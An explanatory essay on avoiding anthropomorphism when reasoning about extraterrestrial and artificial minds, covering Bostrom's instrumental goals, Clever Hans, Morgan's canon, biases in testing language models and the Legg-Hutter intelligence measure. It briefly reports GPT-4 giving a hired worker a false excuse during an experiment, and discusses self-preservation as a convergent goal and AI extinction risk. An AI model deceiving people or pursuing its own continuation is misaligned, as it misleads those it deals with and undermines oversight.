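# Reasoning about alien and artificial minds without assuming they are like ours

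## The problem and its basic terms

People often make claims about minds that nobody has met. Astronomers ask what an extraterrestrial civilisation would build or broadcast, and philosophers ask what a machine far more intelligent than any person would try to do. Hundreds of millions of people now also use AI systems that write fluent English but came about in a way no human mind did. People tend to fill the gaps in their knowledge of such minds with human traits. This is called anthropomorphism, which means ascribing human traits to something non-human without sufficient evidence that it has them. Philosophers, astronomers and AI researchers have tried to work out how to avoid it when reasoning about unfamiliar minds.

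*The Superintelligent Will*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), illustrates the error of assuming that other minds are like ours with an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI. The covers of pulp science-fiction magazines sometimes showed a monstrous alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress. A giant insect with a wholly different evolutionary history would hardly desire women. Yudkowsky guesses that the artist saw attractiveness as a property of the woman herself, like her height, and so assumed the alien would notice it too, without asking what a giant insect would find attractive.

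Bostrom's quotation omits a sentence from the draft of Yudkowsky's (2006) chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which says that people do not reach this conclusion by reasoning that all minds are wired alike. Few would accept that premise if they saw it written down, but it influences their thinking because nobody states it.

Yudkowsky's essay *2-Place and 1-Place Words* restates the mistake in terms of functions. Attractiveness takes two inputs, an admirer and an object, and returns a number from zero upwards. The artist treats it as taking only the object. The woman might score 5 on the artist's scale but 0.01 on the monster's, where a slime mould scores 3. These numbers do not conflict, and every onlooker, human or insect, could agree on all of them once it was clear whose scale each belonged to. The artist goes wrong by ignoring whose scale the 5 belongs to and using it to predict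 what the monster will do.

Someone who has this pointed out may respond with a longer argument, which has more places for a human assumption to enter. Yudkowsky imagines the artist replying that the aliens would soon notice how much nicer soft skin is than a hard shell, and would use their advanced technology to change their own tastes. Even if they could, an insect that likes hard shells has no reason to want to like soft skin unless it already has the human preference that the argument was supposed to explain.

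The covers illustrate the faulty inference clearly, but they are weak evidence of how people actually think. The astronomer S. G. Djorgovski (2025), in *Imagining the Alien*, suggests that the interest in scantily clad women may have come from the magazines' teenage male readers. If so, the artists were drawing what sold and may have had no view about insects.

### One familiar case

Yudkowsky also suggests why the inference comes so easily. Every powerful intelligence that our ancestors met was another human, and humans evolved to predict one another by imagining themselves in the other's place. This works when the two minds are similar, but it can fail even between people. Econlib (2012) retells how the Victorian scientist Francis Galton settled a dispute about whether people have mental images. His detailed surveys showed that some do and some do not. Both groups had assumed that everyone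 was like them, and some people had even invented reasons why the others must be lying or confused.

With an alien or a machine, we have much less resemblance to rely on and very little to use instead. Humans are the one well-studied case of general intelligence, which is roughly the ability to achieve many kinds of goal in many kinds of setting, and the researchers are human themselves. Whether humans are the only case is open to dispute. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) point out that apes presumably have general intelligence too, and ask why apes should not be the standard. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that it does. Even if they are right, a system that learned from human writing is a poor second case, because much of what it has in common with us may have come from us.

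People developed words such as "want", "believe" and "reason" to talk about people, in whom the things each word covers usually occur together. Someone who solves a hard mathematical problem has normally also followed an argument and could explain it. A machine may do some of these things without the others, and then it is unclear whether the word applies. For example, Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that a model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in May 2026, and that researchers still disagree about whether to call what such models do "reasoning".

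### Terms

Theorists have tried to find terms that assume less. An *agent* is a system whose behaviour is well described as choosing actions to achieve its goals, given its beliefs. A dog that scratches at the door because it wants to go out and expects the noise to bring its owner is an agent. The definition does not require consciousness, so a chess program can also qualify. Its next move is easier to predict by asking which moves lead towards checkmate than by tracing its circuits. A stone rolling downhill does not qualify, because describing it as wanting something adds nothing to the physics.

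A *final goal* is something an agent values for its own sake. An *instrumental goal* is something it pursues as a means to something else. Bostrom imagines an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. If that AI tried to get a boat, getting one would be an instrumental goal.

*Convergent instrumental goals* are instrumental goals that would serve a wide range of final goals. Staying in existence is the one that writers on AI argue about most. Bostrom gives the everyday example of filing a tax return. Hardly anyone values filing for its own sake, but people with very different aims do it because failing to would cause trouble that gets in the way of almost any aim. Bostrom uses the example to argue against calling such goals "drives", as the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro had. He objects that the word suggests a felt urge that willpower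 sometimes holds back, and nobody has such an urge to file a tax return.

*Expected utility* is the average of the values an agent assigns to the possible outcomes of an act, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose that the sand-counting AI values each grain it counts at 1. On a sheltered beach it will certainly count 600 grains today. On an exposed beach it will count 1,000 if the day stays dry and 100 if it rains. If it gives dry weather a probability of 0.7, the exposed beach has an expected utility of

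0.7 × 1,000 + 0.3 × 100 = 730,

and an agent that maximises expected utility goes there. If it gives dry weather a probability of only 0.5, the figure falls to 550 and the agent stays on the sheltered beach. The goal is the same in both cases, so an observer who knew the goal and nothing about the agent's beliefs could not have predicted the choice. The calculation works equally well for grains of sand, money or lives saved, which explains its appeal to people who want to discuss minds unlike ours. Whether any actual mind chooses in this way is a separate matter.

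A mind's *generating process* is whatever produced it, such as natural selection, engineering or training on data. When nobody can observe a mind, its generating process may be the best clue to what it is like. Bostrom thinks it would not be surprising if an evolved alien had motives related to food, injury, predators and offspring, because evolution tends to produce creatures that care about these things. This list also describes humans, so it may partly reflect life on Earth, the only place anyone has observed evolution, rather than evolutionary theory alone. The same approach applies to machines. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI systems, told Quanta Magazine (2025) that people who do not understand a model's origins do not understand why anything in it works.

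The machines she had in mind are *language models*. Developers train these AI systems to predict text, most of it written by humans, and usually train them further to act as assistants. If a language model is given the words "the capital of France is", it assigns a high probability to "Paris". ChatGPT is the best-known example.

*SETI* is the search for extraterrestrial intelligence through signals or other traces of technology. Djorgovski dates the first search to 1959–60, when the astronomer Frank Drake looked for radio signals in Project Ozma. A *technosignature* is an observable trace of technology, such as a radio signal or the waste heat that any civilisation using energy must give off. The physicist Freeman Dyson suggested in 1960 that an advanced civilisation might surround its star with structures that capture most of the starlight, and that astronomers could look for the heat. But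 black holes and stars behind dust also give off heat, as Djorgovski notes.

### Three questions

What minds are possible, what minds are likely, and what a given mind will do are different questions, and it is easy to answer one and believe you have answered another. The pulp artist's second defence, that aliens *could* redesign their tastes, is an example. It is a claim about what is possible, but the artist needed a claim about what these aliens would do.

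Questions about possibility concern only whether a certain kind of mind could exist, and a single coherent description of such a mind may be enough to answer them. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is a claim about possibility, that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. Bostrom says in a footnote that the thesis does not imply that giving a superintelligent machine whatever goal one likes would be easy in practice.

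Which minds are likely depends on which generating processes operate, how often, and what they tend to produce. Bostrom addresses this when he writes that an AI with a simple goal, such as counting sand, would be easier to create than one with human-like values. His claim is about engineering, so the orthogonality thesis cannot support it. It seems most plausible for a machine whose designers write its goal down explicitly. Today's best-known systems were instead trained on enormous amounts of human language and images. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute who has worked on AI for decades, says in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) that she would never have dreamed such training could lead so far. If specialists did not foresee which generating process would succeed, their older estimates of which artificial minds are likely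 deserve some caution.

To predict what a mind will do, we need facts about that mind. Bostrom describes three ways to predict the behavior of a superintelligent agent. If its designers were competent enough to give it a particular goal, we can expect it to pursue that goal. If they copied it from a human brain, it may have inherited that person's motives, though the copying or later changes could corrupt them. If its final goals are unknown, we can ask which instrumental goals would serve almost any final goal. Even then, Bostrom says, we could predict the kind of thing the agent would seek and still fail to foresee the steps it would take.

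Reasoning about alien and artificial minds doesn't require a theory that covers every possible mind. Yudkowsky uses multiplication as an analogy. No general method can determine, for every possible program, whether it multiplies numbers correctly, but engineers still build chips that multiply reliably because they choose designs they understand. Similarly, a claim about what "an intelligence" would do has to hold for every possible mind, so it is much harder to defend than a claim about one system whose construction is known.

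### Aliens and AI

People often discuss aliens and AI together because it is easy to make the same mistake about both, assuming that their minds are like ours. Djorgovski describes AI as in effect an alien intelligence that humans have made on Earth, with principles, materials and architecture very different from a brain's. He adds that popular culture has transferred its old fears of Martians to AI. Mitchell also accepts the description "alien" because AI systems learn and work so differently from people.

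Extraterrestrial and artificial minds are alien in different ways. An extraterrestrial that evolved would be a product of natural selection, as we are, but would share none of our history or culture. A language model has no evolutionary past and no body to feed, but it has learned from an immense amount of human writing. So an argument from evolution may hold for the extraterrestrial but fail for the language model, and the reverse may be true of an argument from human culture. Bostrom wrote in 2012 that an AI could be far less human-like in its motives than a space alien. That is a claim about what is possible, and it leaves open how human-like the motives of any existing system are, if it has motives.

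Nobody has observed an alien. Djorgovski reports that astronomers have confirmed more than 5,000 planets around other stars and estimate that the Milky Way contains a few hundred billion, but he finds no compelling evidence that any reported UFO came from beyond Earth. Claims about alien minds therefore rest on theory, analogy with life on Earth, and interpretations of the lack of signals.

AI systems exist, and researchers can run experiments on them. Mitchell describes a system that seemed good at reasoning about diagrams in scientific papers. It could still answer the questions when experimenters removed the diagrams, apparently because the wording of the questions was associated with the right answers. Researchers can also copy software exactly, so they can give identical copies of a system slightly different versions of a question, which no psychologist can do with a person. Mariya Toneva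 (2026), in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, proposes using AI models in brain research much as biologists use mice and fruit flies, as organisms that researchers can perturb and evolve.

Researchers can often consult records as well. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has told audiences that the language model GPT-4 hired a human worker to solve a visual puzzle for it and lied to him about being a robot. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) checked the story against the experimenters' transcripts, which show that they had told GPT-4 to hire someone and had supplied the account and a false name. GPT-4 came up with the false excuse itself. Its motives are open to debate, but the transcripts provide a record of what happened from which to start.

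Researchers can also look inside the systems, but they do not yet understand much of what they find. According to TechSpot, a modern language model contains hundreds of billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and some researchers now trace signals through them as biologists might study an unfamiliar organism. Martin Wattenberg of Harvard, in Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025), compares the work to gardening, because a person can grow a tomato plant from seed without knowing how it works. Mitchell adds that outsiders usually do not know what a model's training data contained, and that AI researchers rarely repeat one another's experiments. Some non-profit groups publish everything about their models, but those models are less capable than commercial ones.

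These advantages apply only to systems that exist. A superintelligence, a system that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain, is for now closer to an extraterrestrial mind, because nobody has one to test. We may learn something about superintelligence from experiments on language models, but how much depends on whether a similar process would produce it.

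## Anthropomorphism and the opposite errors

Attributing a human trait to an animal is anthropomorphic when there isn't good evidence for it, so an anthropomorphic claim may still be true. Someone who decides that a dog feels guilty because it looks guilty has poor evidence, even if dogs do feel guilt. A researcher who has good evidence that an animal has a trait can say so without anthropomorphism, however human the trait is.

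People who try hard to avoid anthropomorphism can make the opposite error. The primatologist Frans de Waal (1997) coined the term *anthropodenial* in *Are we in anthropodenial?* for blindness to the human-like traits of other animals, or to the animal-like traits of humans.

Anthropocentrism is the mistake of using the human case as the standard for defining, searching for or judging other minds. The philosopher Cameron Buckner, in *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum*, describes several ways psychologists do this. They may test animals only on tasks that suit people, or find animals interesting only when they behave like us. They may also take a vague word such as "memory" and define it so that nothing below the human level counts. Buckner compares this to someone who has just been thinking of Patrick Stewart and so demands fewer hairs before calling a man bald.

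In a worse version, which he calls *anthropofabulation*, the standard is an inflated picture of what humans do. His main example is theory of mind, the ability to work out what others see, want or believe. Some sceptics say that chimpanzees lack it because they do not reason abstractly about mental states across many situations. These sceptics concede that people seldom do so in everyday life either.

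*Mechanomorphism* means assuming that a machine's mind must have the traits of familiar machines, such as coldness or strict logic. Like anthropomorphism, it attributes traits without evidence, but it takes them from machines such as lawnmowers and calculators instead of from people.

Psychologists worked out much of the method for avoiding these errors on animals, and their most famous case is a horse.

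### Clever Hans

In 1904 a horse called Hans was answering questions in a courtyard in Berlin. His owner, von Osten, had worked with him for four years and did not charge spectators. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes the performances in *Clever Hans*. Hans tapped out answers with his right forefoot. When asked to add 2/5 and 1/2, he tapped 9 and then 10. He spelled German words by tapping the row and place of each letter in a table, and he could indicate which note spoiled a chord. Experienced educators put him at about the level of a child of 13 or 14.

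Many sceptics suspected a trick involving von Osten's slouch hat, his long coat or his habit of reaching into a pocket full of carrots. But Hans also answered other people, and a professional trainer who spent a long time looking for signals found none.

Pfungst saw that ordinary performances could not show whether Hans worked out the answers himself, because the questioner usually knew them. He compared trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which nobody present did. To test reading, he had someone hold up numbered cards so that only Hans could see them. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number in Hans's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. Pfungst alternated the two kinds of trial so that nobody could blame Hans's failures on tiredness or a bad mood.

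| Task | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when the questioner did not |
|---|---|---|
| Reading numerals | 98% of 42 trials | 8% of 49 trials |
| Finding a written word | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |

Hans evidently needed something from the questioner, and Pfungst used large blinders to test whether it was something Hans had to see. Hans answered correctly in 89% of the trials in which he could see the questioner and in 6% of those in which he certainly could not. Pfungst then found the cue by watching von Osten closely. After asking a question, people bent slightly forward to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they unintentionally jerked their heads up very slightly, and he stopped.

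Pfungst finally made the movements on purpose. He told Hans to add 3 and 4 but kept still until the 14th tap, and Hans stopped there. If Pfungst stooped to write a note, Hans began tapping without being asked a question. The further Pfungst leaned forward, the faster Hans tapped. Admirers had taken Hans's faster tapping for large numbers as a sign of intelligence.

These deliberate trials are the strongest part of the case. Stopwatch measurements of whether von Osten's head moved before the horse stopped had given mixed results, because his movements were so slight. Once Pfungst could produce any answer he liked, right or wrong, there was no need to suppose that Hans was doing arithmetic. The trials also undermine his admirers' excuse that Hans could tell when a questioner didn't know the answer and lost respect for him, since Pfungst knew the sum of 3 and 4 and still got 14.

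Pfungst concluded that Hans could not count, but the trials show only that he was not counting when he answered. Questioners rewarded him with bread and carrots for stopping at the right moment, and he could tell when to stop by watching their heads, so he had no need to learn numbers. The trials don't show whether a horse could learn to count under different training. They do show that Hans reacted to movements that spectators missed even when they watched closely, an ability nobody had thought to test.

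### Morgan's canon and its critics

Ten years earlier the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan had proposed a rule, known as Morgan's canon, against interpreting an action as the work of a higher mental faculty if a faculty lower on the psychological scale could account for it. The rule favours Pfungst's kind of explanation because reacting to a movement takes a lower faculty than doing arithmetic. Simon Fitzpatrick, in *Against Morgan's Canon*, reports that the rule still has significant influence on the study of animal minds despite many critiques.

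Psychologists have often misread Morgan's canon as a rule that simpler explanations are better. *Lloyd Morgan's Canon*, an article on this misreading, dates it to at least 1899. Morgan's own reasons were evolutionary. *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon* (Clatterbuck and Sober, 2025) traces them to two assumptions: an organism with a higher faculty must also have the lower one, and a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new advantage. If the lower faculty could produce everything an animal does, then, since the animal has that faculty in any case, the higher one would have added no advantage for natural selection to favour.

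Clatterbuck and Sober call this a good argument within Morgan's framework, though defending the canon is not their main aim. The argument gives much less support to a canon for machines. Natural selection did not produce chess programs, and a chess program never had the simpler abilities, such as recognising a face, that a child has long before learning chess.

The canon also leaves open what to conclude when a higher and a lower explanation both fit. Buckner thinks researchers should stay agnostic until an experiment separates the two, but he notes that many psychologists in practice presume the lower explanation until the evidence rules it out. On that stricter reading, a ban on human comparisons assumes that the animal lacks the trait. Sober has objected that preferring false denials to false attributions is just preferring one bias to the other. In 2005 he wrote that "the only prophylactic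 we need is empiricism". The Hans affair supports him. Sceptics who presumed the horse could not calculate were right, but they were wrong about the hat and the carrots, and it took experiments to find the real cue.

*Anthropomorphism & Anthropectomy*, whose title pairs attributing human traits with cutting them away, also treats the canon as biased, but argues instead that the field does best when researchers with opposite biases compete. That seems reasonable as long as they agree on which experimental results would count against their views.

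De Waal's objection starts from a 1996 incident at Brookfield Zoo in Chicago, where a three-year-old boy fell 20 feet into the primate exhibit. A gorilla called Binti Jua picked him up, cradled him, patted his back and carried him to a doorway. Some scientists attributed this to a confused maternal instinct, since people had raised her and taught her parenting skills with a stuffed animal. De Waal replies that nobody raises such doubts about a person who rescues an injured dog, even if that person grew up around a kennel.

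Each explanation of the rescue is simpler in a different way. Confused instinct requires a less sophisticated mental process in the gorilla. Sympathy requires a smaller difference between two closely related species, because if people and gorillas behave alike, it takes fewer assumptions to suppose that the same process is at work in both. There is no obvious way to weigh one kind of simplicity against the other. *The Varieties of Parsimony in Psychology* describes this as a general problem, in which researchers make conflicting claims about which account is simplest and have had no systematic way to choose.

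The argument from kinship has limits, as de Waal's own examples show. Primatologists have learned from long observation that a rhesus monkey's grin signals submission, though it looks like delight to someone who knows only people. De Waal therefore wants researchers to use human comparisons as a source of hypotheses. Someone who suspects that chimpanzees give false alarms to distract others from stolen food can work out what evidence would demonstrate deception and look for it.

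De Waal's argument also depends on common descent. As quoted in *As Smart Emotional Apes We're Not Alone So Let's Get Over It*, he says that anthropodenial becomes more dangerous the closer a species is to us, and that anthropomorphism becomes riskier the more distant the species is. An extraterrestrial would presumably share no ancestor with us, so any likeness would need another explanation, such as the same trait having evolved separately. A language model has no ancestors but learned from human writing, so it has no clear place on de Waal's scale.

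### The costs of being wrong

De Waal asks whether we would rather risk overestimating or underestimating animal minds, and says there is no simple answer. One reason is that the harm from each error depends on what someone does with the conclusion.

Buckner gives the example of a low-ranking animal that has to judge whether a dominant one is angry. Missing the signs could mean death, while running away for nothing wastes only a little effort. Suppose that a missed attack costs 99 units and a needless flight costs 1. If *p* is the probability that the other animal is angry, running away has the lower expected cost whenever

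99 × *p* > 1 × (1 − *p*),

which is true for any *p* above 0.01. The animal does best to act as if the other were angry even when it probably isn't.

The same reasoning applies to judging animals and machines. A keeper deciding whether to trust a gorilla with a child should want very strong evidence that it can feel sympathy. If the keeper is deciding whether the gorilla might suffer when kept alone, much weaker evidence of a social and emotional life is enough to justify finding it a companion. A hospital that relies on a program's diagnoses risks more by overestimating what the program understands, while a security team asking whether a program could break into its network risks more by underestimating what the program can do.

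None of this changes how likely it is that the gorilla or the program has the trait. Someone who acts on a 1% chance should still report it as a 1% chance. Researchers usually treat a false positive as worse than a false negative, which may be a sensible way to keep weak claims out of the literature. But under this convention, readers can easily mistake a failure to show an ability for evidence that the ability is absent.

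### Unfair tests of language models

To counter anthropofabulation, Buckner adopts David Hume's principle that a mental operation shared by people and animals should be explained in the same way in both. Researchers should be as sceptical about the human subjects as about the animals, and should test both under comparable conditions. Buckner cites a review by the primatologist Christophe Boesch, who found that experiments on theory of mind had regularly tested humans and apes under different conditions. For example, they compared captive chimpanzees with free-ranging humans, and children whose parents were nearby with apes whose parents were not.

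Millière and Rathkopf (2024) argue in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* that language models can get similarly unequal treatment. They distinguish performance, how closely behaviour meets the standard of success on a task, from competence, the capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats performs well without competence, and a competent student who panics may perform badly. Psychologists allow for both possibilities in people, but Millière and Rathkopf say that researchers who study language models almost always use the distinction to discount a success and hardly ever to excuse a failure.

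Millière and Rathkopf call the assumption that failure always reveals a lack of competence *auxiliary oversight*, because it overlooks incidental, or auxiliary, features of the test. One of their examples is a 2024 study by Hu and Frank, which compared two ways of testing whether models are sensitive to grammar. The first was to show a model the sentences "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and ask which was better English. The second was to check which sentence the model treated as more probable. The second method often gave better results. A model can apparently track whether a verb agrees with its subject and still do badly at the separate task of judging a sentence.

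Unequal preparation can also distort a comparison. Lakretz and colleagues found that people beat language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Lampinen gave models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

Excuses of this kind need checking, because von Osten had one too. A dispute over letter puzzles shows how difficult the checking can be. In one such puzzle, ABC changes to ABE, and the solver has to change MNO in the same way. Webb and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models matched or beat the average person on puzzles like this. Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, found that the models did worse, and took this as evidence that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy.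 Webb and colleagues answered that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the new alphabet, which the models did badly without a tool, such as a program that counts for them.

Millière and Rathkopf's answer differs from von Osten's excuse only if it passes a test that could have refuted it. For example, if counting is the obstacle, a model should do much better once a tool does the counting. Their own criterion is whether the failure comes from parts of the system that play no role in its normal successes. This criterion is good, but applying it often means looking inside the model, and they warn that researchers can find a pattern there that contributes little to what the model does.

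Geiping and colleagues gave a cleaner demonstration in 2025, using an experimental model that can go over a problem internally any number of times before it answers. One problem asks what was too big when someone putting glow sticks in jars had to get larger jars. After a few passes the model favoured "jars", and after more passes it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks". The model and the question were the same throughout, so the early failure did not show that the model was unable to solve the problem. This result supports the claim about auxiliary factors, but it also exposes a weakness in the definition of competence. Without a limit on what counts as "ideal conditions", a defender could excuse any failure by saying that the system needed more time.

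Millière and Rathkopf's other bias, *mechanistic chauvinism*, is the assumption that if a model reaches the right answer by a different route from a person's, its method must lack generality. They imagine a model that has learned a general procedure for addition, but not the one that people use. This model can still add, because its procedure works on new cases. A model that had merely memorised a huge table of sums could not, because it would fail on any sum missing from the table.

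The addition example is hypothetical, but researchers have found something close to it. Nanda and colleagues trained a small network on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, in which 9 + 5 = 2, and found that it had formed a general procedure. For a time, answers memorised earlier interfered with that procedure, so the network still made mistakes on new sums. A tester who looked only at its scores during that period would have missed the procedure.

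One could argue that humans are the right yardstick because they are the only undisputed case of thinking with language, and because models learn from human text. Millière and Rathkopf agree that research has to start from human abilities, but they object to treating every feature of the human case as a requirement. If the definition of reasoning required neurons, no experiment could ever show a computer reasoning, and whether computers can reason would no longer be an empirical question.

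Comparing a model with humans also requires an accurate picture of human performance. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) applies Buckner's term "anthropofabulation", which means judging other minds against an inflated view of human abilities, to tests of grammar. Researchers may demand near-perfect scores from a model while dismissing people's mistakes as slips. To be consistent, they should either treat some of the model's mistakes as slips too or count people's mistakes as failures.

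Ibrahim and Cheng's *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) analyses hundreds of thousands of research articles and finds that anthropomorphic wording is widespread and growing. It also identifies assumptions behind the wording, including that language models must reason in natural language and that benchmarks made for humans are the right way to evaluate them. Both assumptions are anthropocentric by the definitions used here, because they take the human way of doing things as the standard. Geiping's model is a counterexample to the first, because it improves its answers without putting the intermediate steps into words. But counting words in articles can't show how often researchers have wrongly dismissed a competent model, so it remains uncertain how common mechanistic chauvinism is.

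### Kasparov and *The Matrix*

Mechanistic chauvinists deny that a machine's success counts, while mechanomorphism can lead people to predict that the machine won't succeed at all. Nate Soares and Yudkowsky give an example in *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, an essay on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In 1989 the world chess champion Garry Kasparov called the idea of a computer champion ridiculous, saying that a machine would always be a mere tool and that intelligence included intuition and imagination. In 1996 IBM's Deep Blue offered him a pawn, which he called "a wonderful and extremely human move". He had thought that no computer could see the long-term point of such a sacrifice. He won that match but lost the rematch in 1997.

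Deep Blue searched through an enormous number of continuations and judged the resulting positions by fairly simple rules. This was enough to find moves that looked inspired, even though it had nothing like a grandmaster's intuition. Soares and Yudkowsky guess that Kasparov had pictured a human player with the intuitive parts removed. If so, his mechanomorphism rested on the anthropocentric assumption that good chess requires whatever humans use to play it.

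They also reject faulty arguments for conclusions close to their own. They believe advanced AI could wipe out humanity, but they reject the argument that it would do so because it resented working without pay, since that assumes human emotions. They also don't accept that it would carry on with a task like a runaway lawnmower, never knowing that people wanted something else. A system good enough at predicting the world would know what people wanted, whether or not it cared.

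Soares and Yudkowsky find both errors at once in the film *The Matrix*, in which intelligent machines are disgusted by human emotion and illogic. The first error is to assume that machines are cold and logical inside because familiar machines have no feelings. The second is to assume that such minds would find emotional creatures disgusting. Disgust is itself an emotion, so the second assumption contradicts the first.

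The definitions mostly support this. The first step is mechanomorphism, and the second is anthropomorphism if we have no reason beyond our own reactions to think such a machine would feel disgust. The contradiction is less certain, because it requires "cold" to mean having no feelings at all, and a mind could lack sympathy and still feel disgust. A machine might also work to keep emotional people out of its way because they were hard to predict, without feeling anything about them. The screenwriters were free to give their machines any traits, but it is an error to treat the film as evidence of what real machines would feel.

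## Defining intelligence without taking humans as the measure

Astronomers who search for extraterrestrial intelligence use the ability to build a transmitter as their working definition of intelligence, because a transmitter is what we could detect from Earth. Jill Tarter and Jim Miller call this definition pragmatic in *Detecting Intelligence*.

Defining intelligence as the ability to build a radio transmitter excludes every animal on Earth except us. The Planetary Society points out that ravens make tools and bonobos behave remarkably like people, but only one species has built radio telescopes. The definition also excludes humans for most of their history. Isaac Newton could not have built a transmitter, because that takes a society with the right materials and a long record of discoveries in physics. Whether a species qualifies therefore depends on its technology as well as its members'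 minds. The Drake equation, a formula for estimating how many civilisations we could communicate with, has separate factors for the fraction of living planets that develop intelligence and the fraction of civilisations that develop signalling technology. Under this definition, the factor for technology would be almost redundant.

In *Searching for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, Tarter accepts the distinction between technology and intelligence. She titles her opening section "Technology, Not Intelligence" and defines SETI by the deliberate technological actions it looks for. Requiring a radio transmitter is a sensible rule for deciding what to search for, but it would exclude a planet of highly intelligent creatures without radios.

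In *Natural intelligence and anthropic reasoning* (2020), the biologist Predrag Slijepcevic objects that SETI recognises only minds like ours with technology like ours. He argues that all organisms, from bacteria upwards, are cognitive agents because they sense their surroundings and process what they sense. This definition doesn't use humans as the threshold, but since it includes every organism, we still need a way to describe the difference between a bacterium and a physicist.

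*Xenology*, a book on extraterrestrial life, suggests defining intelligence by what it does, since alien brains may be built differently from ours. Some writers have done this with a checklist that includes reasoning, toolmaking and language. But people wrote the list, and they chose abilities they are proud of. To avoid this bias, a definition would need a more general account of what intelligence does.

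### A measure over all environments

The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to provide one. They started from definitions that experts had given of human intelligence and reduced them to a single idea, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turned this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π)

- π is the agent, which can be any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
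- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. The sum, Σ, covers every environment that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(μ, π) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's description length, the number of bits in the shortest program that describes it to a chosen computer, called the *reference machine*.
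- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with each extra bit of description.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

In one of Legg and Hutter's environments, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins it should always guess one, which wins half the time. If the coins are biased, a good agent notices and changes its guess. This description doesn't depend on whether the agent has a brain, eyes or a language. Rewards take the place of instructions, as they do when people train animals.

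The weights express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. A more complicated formula also gives 2, 4, 6, 8 but continues with 58. Legg and Hutter think an intelligent agent should bet on the simpler pattern, so they give simple environments more weight. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging performance across many environments but rejects this use of Occam's razor.

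By this measure the chess computer Deep Blue scores very low, because it can do only one complicated thing. A crude program that records which actions have led to rewards scores higher, because it can learn a little in almost any environment. Legg and Hutter don't know how well a person would score. Much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from human senses, and they suggest that some learning algorithms might score higher than a person.

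Nobody can calculate these scores exactly, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this makes it hard to build a practical test from the definition. The choice of reference machine is a more serious problem, because a definition can be correct even if it is hard to apply.

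### The choice of reference machine

Suppose there are only two environments, A and B. On one reference machine, A has a description length of 3 bits and B has one of 5, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. An A-specialist earns a reward of 1 in A and 0 in B, and a B-specialist does the reverse. Now suppose another reference machine swaps the two lengths.

| Reference machine | A-specialist's score | B-specialist's score |
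|---|---|---|
| A has length 3, B has length 5 | 1/8 | 1/32 |
| A has length 5, B has length 3 | 1/32 | 1/8 |

The agents behave as before, but the ranking has reversed. Reference machines can differ in this way for the same reason that programming languages do. If a language had a built-in command for chess, chess would be one of the simplest environments, and Deep Blue would score highly.

Legg and Hutter acknowledge that changing the machine can change the ranking. They argue in defence that any such machine can imitate any other by running a translation program, so description lengths can differ by at most a fixed number of bits. But each bit of difference changes the weight by a factor of 2. Two bits changed the weights in the table by a factor of 4, and a translation program of 100 bits would allow a factor of about 10^30.

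*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how badly the choice of reference machine can affect an agent's behavior. The paper studies AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score when it and the measure use the same reference machine. Leike and Hutter constructed a machine that gives a large weight to a world that behaves normally as long as the agent follows some arbitrary rule, but never rewards it again if it breaks the rule. An AIXI built on this machine follows the rule as long as it expects doing so to bring in some minimum reward. Because it never breaks the rule, it never finds out that nothing bad would have happened.

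The choice of starting assumption matters more for agents than for predictors. A predictor sees the right answer after every guess in a sequence, so a bad starting assumption adds only a limited number of mistakes. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike's doctoral thesis, states that no similar guarantee can exist for the agent AIXI.

Leike and Hutter prove that an AIXI built on the wrong reference machine can score as close as you like to the minimum. They also prove that for any rule a computer can follow, including "do nothing", some reference machine gives it almost the highest possible score. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

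Legg and Hutter expected switching between simple machines to make little difference to highly intelligent agents. That may be true, and a natural machine might give sensible results where machines designed to cause trouble do not, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of "natural". One attempt looked for machines that other machines could easily imitate, but it failed for mathematical reasons. Another proposal is to accept only machines with a short translation to some standard machine, but someone has to choose the standard machine.

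Legg and Hutter claimed that their measure of intelligence is "in no way anthropocentric". This is true of the formula, which contains no reference to humans. But anyone who uses it has to decide which environments count as simple, and a person who decides by what feels simple will be using a human standard.

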